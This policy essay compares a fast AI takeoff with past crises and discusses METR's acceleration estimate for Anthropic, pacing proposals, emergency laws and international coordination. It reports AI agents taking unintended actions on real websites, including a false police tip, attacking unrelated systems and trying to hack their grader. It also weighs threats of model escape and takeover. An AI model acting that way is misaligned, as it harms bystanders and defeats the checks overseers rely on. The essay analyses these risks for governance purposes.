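- **September:** The White House announced an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice-president praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them.
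- **October:** The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

Officials could use a 30-day assessment to catch a dangerous model before its release, but not to decide what to do once a model was causing harm.

Other governments have taken some steps too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). The paper also warns that policymakers lack a shared definition of loss of control, which would make it hard to agree on a threshold. South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart focuses on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports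 the prime minister, co-hosted a day of AI scenarios in spring 2025. CIGI's report on the day, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to immediately start assessing the most difficult scenarios.

These measures do not include a public plan for deciding when an AI incident becomes a national emergency and who then takes charge. Governments may have secret plans, and they have good reasons not to tell attackers which systems they would shut down first. But the companies and utilities that would have to shut those systems down need to know their part beforehand.

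## Where an AI takeoff would resemble past crises and where it would not

An AI takeoff would probably resemble an epidemic more than a bank failure or a missile crisis, because the danger would grow over months without a fixed deadline. It would be harder to handle because private companies run the systems and hold most of the evidence about them, and because a country or company that slows down may fear that its rivals won't. How much governments can learn from past crises depends on how fast the takeoff is.

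### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

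The main evidence was an index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would still have been about 1.2 times as fast as before (1.9 − 0.8 × 0.9).

These figures fit the early part of a takeoff that lasts months or years. Kulveit and technicalities (2022), in *Hinges and crises*, argue that Covid-19 is a useful model for that kind of takeoff. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, had worked on the pandemic. The essay names four conditions under which its lessons could carry over:

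- the crisis unfolds over weeks or years
- governments have some role
- people can see at least part of the risk
- the general population is involved in some way

AI in late 2026 roughly meets all four conditions, although the third is doubtful. According to the essay, Covid-19 is a much less useful comparison if an AI system improves itself explosively within hours. A commenter, Donald Hobson, described such a case, in which a researcher runs promising new code and nobody else notices until it is too late. Kulveit replied that he gave this scenario less weight than some others do.

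The closest match among past crises for an AI takeoff within hours is 11 September 2001, when the shoot-down order reached the air defence sector 28 minutes after the last hijacked plane had crashed. In a takeoff that fast, the outcome would depend almost entirely on what people on the spot already had permission to do.

### Deadlines that keep returning

A bank rescue has to be ready by Monday, and the Cuban missile crisis ended when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Epidemics have no fixed end date, but each wave slows as more people become immune or avoid contact. An AI takeoff might also slow if chips or electricity ran short. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Readers can't check METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

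*METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of coding tasks AI can complete has recently doubled about every 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold a year. That is far slower than the three-day doubling of infections in March 2020, so a government would have weeks to decide where Johnson had days. But a government can lift a lockdown when a wave has passed, whereas AI systems would not become less capable after an emergency, and the government would face the same decision again with each new model.

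Officials would therefore probably work to deadlines that companies set, such as the date a developer plans to start training a model or release it. A company can move that date earlier or later, so officials would also have to decide how much to trust it.

### What outsiders can see

In March 2020 Britain could not count its infections because it tested too few people. Outsiders also have an incomplete view of AI progress, because they mostly see the models that companies release, while the companies use stronger ones internally. Mowshowitz writes that one estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when its internal models were included. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had been steady apart from one jump.

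Companies' own reports don't fully solve this problem. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier METR review (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

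Anthropic also took a long time to notice some of its models' actions. On 9 October 2026 it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies, during tests and internal use. In one case in July, a model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

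The false tip did almost no harm. But if the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.5 months, it grows by nearly half in two months. A developer that took that long to notice a serious problem would by then be dealing with more capable systems than the ones that caused it.

### Who holds the facts and the switches

Kennedy's government owned the U-2s that photographed Cuba, and in 1933 the Treasury had its own bank examiners. Governments have no comparable source of information about advanced AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, notes that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI can do and how it fails.

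METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that companies can keep much of this control even when they cooperate. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the United Kingdom and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the evidence.

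Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is respectable, because publishing it could speed up the race that worries METR. But that is a weaker reason to refuse the evidence to a government that can keep it secret.

As a partial remedy, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading developer give outside evaluators access like that of employees. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had to rely on the bank's own assurances, so AI evaluators would need to see the data themselves, and quickly.

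The companies can also shut off their own systems, which can be an advantage. After the incidents it reported in October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. No government could have done that as fast without Anthropic's help. The danger is greater when the company doesn't know about the problem, or when it would lose a lead over its rivals by stopping.

### Whether rivals can pause together

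Roosevelt's bank holiday worked partly because it closed every bank at once, whereas closures in single states had spread the panic. AI companies face a similar problem, because a company that stops alone may fall behind.

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period during which developers could not use a new leading model to help build later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days but Anthropic adopted 14. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay substantial because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The day before the essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement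 for a large advance in its own model.

Suppose each new model doubles capability, the first takes twelve months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The sixth to tenth models would take about 22 days in total. A 14-day wait before work on each of them would stretch that to about three months, and a 90-day wait to more than fifteen months. These are upper limits, because the company could keep working with its older models during each wait. Early in a takeoff, when a model takes a year to build, a 90-day wait makes much less difference.

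Critics attack the proposal from both sides:

- Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a runaway process would need six more generations of models. Six such waits would add at most 84 days.
- David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would use the rules to protect its own position, according to Axios (December 2026).

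Sacks has some grounds for suspicion. Amodei wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage", and a wait that applied equally to everyone would tend to keep the leading developer ahead. But a rule that benefits Anthropic can still reduce the danger. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside the company.

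Verification looks feasible within one country, because evaluators inside each company could check whether researchers were using a new model. It is much harder between the United States and China. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models and training methods, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

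### What cannot be undone

A developer can resume training after a delay, but nobody can reliably recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, have been stolen and copied. An escaped model is like a virus that has spread beyond the first outbreak, so acting is easiest before anyone can be sure that it is necessary. Anthropic said it would use part of its six-week delay to protect its model weights.

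The AI incidents of 2026 did little lasting damage. Amodei's September essay describes one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A group of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei also wants new rules, but the grounds for his forecast don't depend on his motives.

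Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced ones might misbehave. Researchers can learn much more from current models. His argument is strongest if the developer names in advance the tests it will run during a pause and the results that would lead it to extend the pause.

### Which laws would apply

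The European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the European Union, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. These powers are broad but slow to use. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies.

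The law may also fail to cover the most dangerous stage of a takeoff. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers tests inside a company. Even if they are wrong, a ban on selling a model in Europe would not stop an American developer from using it in the United States to build the next one.

American presidents have no law written for an AI emergency, and the older ones fit badly:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president wide control over transactions, but the threat must come largely from abroad. A system that escaped from a laboratory in California might not qualify.
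- The Defense Production Act of 1950 helps the government get companies to produce what it needs. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, but it says little about making them stop.
- The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Whether a data centre counts is unclear.

A president who stretched one of these laws might lose in court faster than the Swiss authorities did. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. An unlawful order could still harm a company during a wait of that length, or the ruling could stop the government before it had dealt with the danger.

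Congress could settle the question beforehand. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes one of several frameworks under discussion in June and reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found in September that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but not likely to do it quickly. Amodei's outline would cover work inside the companies, which would have to assess the risks each time they began training a leading model or using one internally.

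### Whether a crisis would bring countries together

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could achieve what ordinary diplomacy has not. When the harm from doing nothing becomes obvious, governments have less time and less reason to object, and experts' old warnings become politically useful. Their examples include the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to new international safety rules, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to tighter rules for banks. They don't claim that crises reliably produce good rules. They want governments to draft treaties now, give national AI security institutes a formal role in emergencies, and set up private channels between rival states.

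The Cuban missile crisis supports part of this argument. Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct communications link eight months later, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could detect those tests from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests, which could not always be detected that way, because the two governments could not agree on inspections.

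Training an AI model is closer to an underground nuclear test, because an outsider can see a large data centre but not what it is computing. The first agreement after Chernobyl came within five months and required countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, but it did not limit reactor construction. An AI crisis might also produce a reporting agreement quickly without limiting the pace of training. The United States and China have already taken a step towards such an agreement. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House moves towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

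A crisis can also divide countries, especially if they disagree about who caused it, as participants did in the RAND exercises. Treaties drafted in advance would be of little use until governments agreed on what had happened.

### Seven predictions

| Feature | Prediction | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The first binding emergency limit on AI will follow an incident or a company's planned launch | A government imposes one because a measured rate of progress has passed a level set in advance |
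| Visibility | Officials will hear of the first serious AI emergency from a developer, a victim or the press | A public agency detects it first |
| Control | Officials will need the developer's staff to stop the system | A government stops it without them |
| Pausing | No other leading developer will adopt a wait of 60 days or more by the end of 2027 unless the law requires it | One does, and lets outsiders check |
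| Reversibility | The first emergency measure will be one that officials can lift, such as suspending access to a model | They begin with a step they can't take back, such as destroying equipment |
| Legal powers | The first American emergency order will rely on a law passed before 2026 | It relies on a new law written for AI |
| Rivals abroad | The United States and China will agree on reporting incidents before they agree on limits to training | They agree on limits with inspections first |

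The prediction about legal powers has the most historical support, because governments stretched old statutes in 1933, 2008 and 2020. The prediction about reversibility has the least, because Ireland's first major step in 2008 was a guarantee it could not take back. New Zealand is a partial counterexample to the first prediction, because it used alert levels it had already published to lock down before anyone there had died of COVID-19. A country that had agreed on similar levels for AI could also act before anyone was hurt.

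### One crisis or many

Most of these predictions assume that somebody will recognise an emergency. Kulveit, replying to comments on his essay, described several routes to a dangerous future that might never produce one clear crisis. In one, companies gradually hand more of their decisions to AI. The systems are at first only slightly better than existing management, and nobody gains a decisive advantage, but everything speeds up and world politics changes. Other routes include a serious cyberattack that makes governments respond and persuasive AI that destabilises politics.

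Others doubt that there will be a takeoff at all. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor, who says the big companies are jumping on a "hype train", and the sceptic Giansiracusa, who expects AI to keep progressing but says it may or may not speed up. METR's finding is evidence that the acceleration is more than marketing, particularly since METR took no payment from Anthropic. But a doubling of speed at one company is compatible with Giansiracusa's view.

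If change is gradual, governments will have time for ordinary legislation, and the main risk is that they never feel enough pressure to pass it. They might instead face a series of small emergencies that let them practise. South Korea, for example, prepared well for Covid-19 after its experience with MERS. But a run of harmless AI incidents could mislead officials, as memories of swine flu did in Britain's Cygnus exercise.
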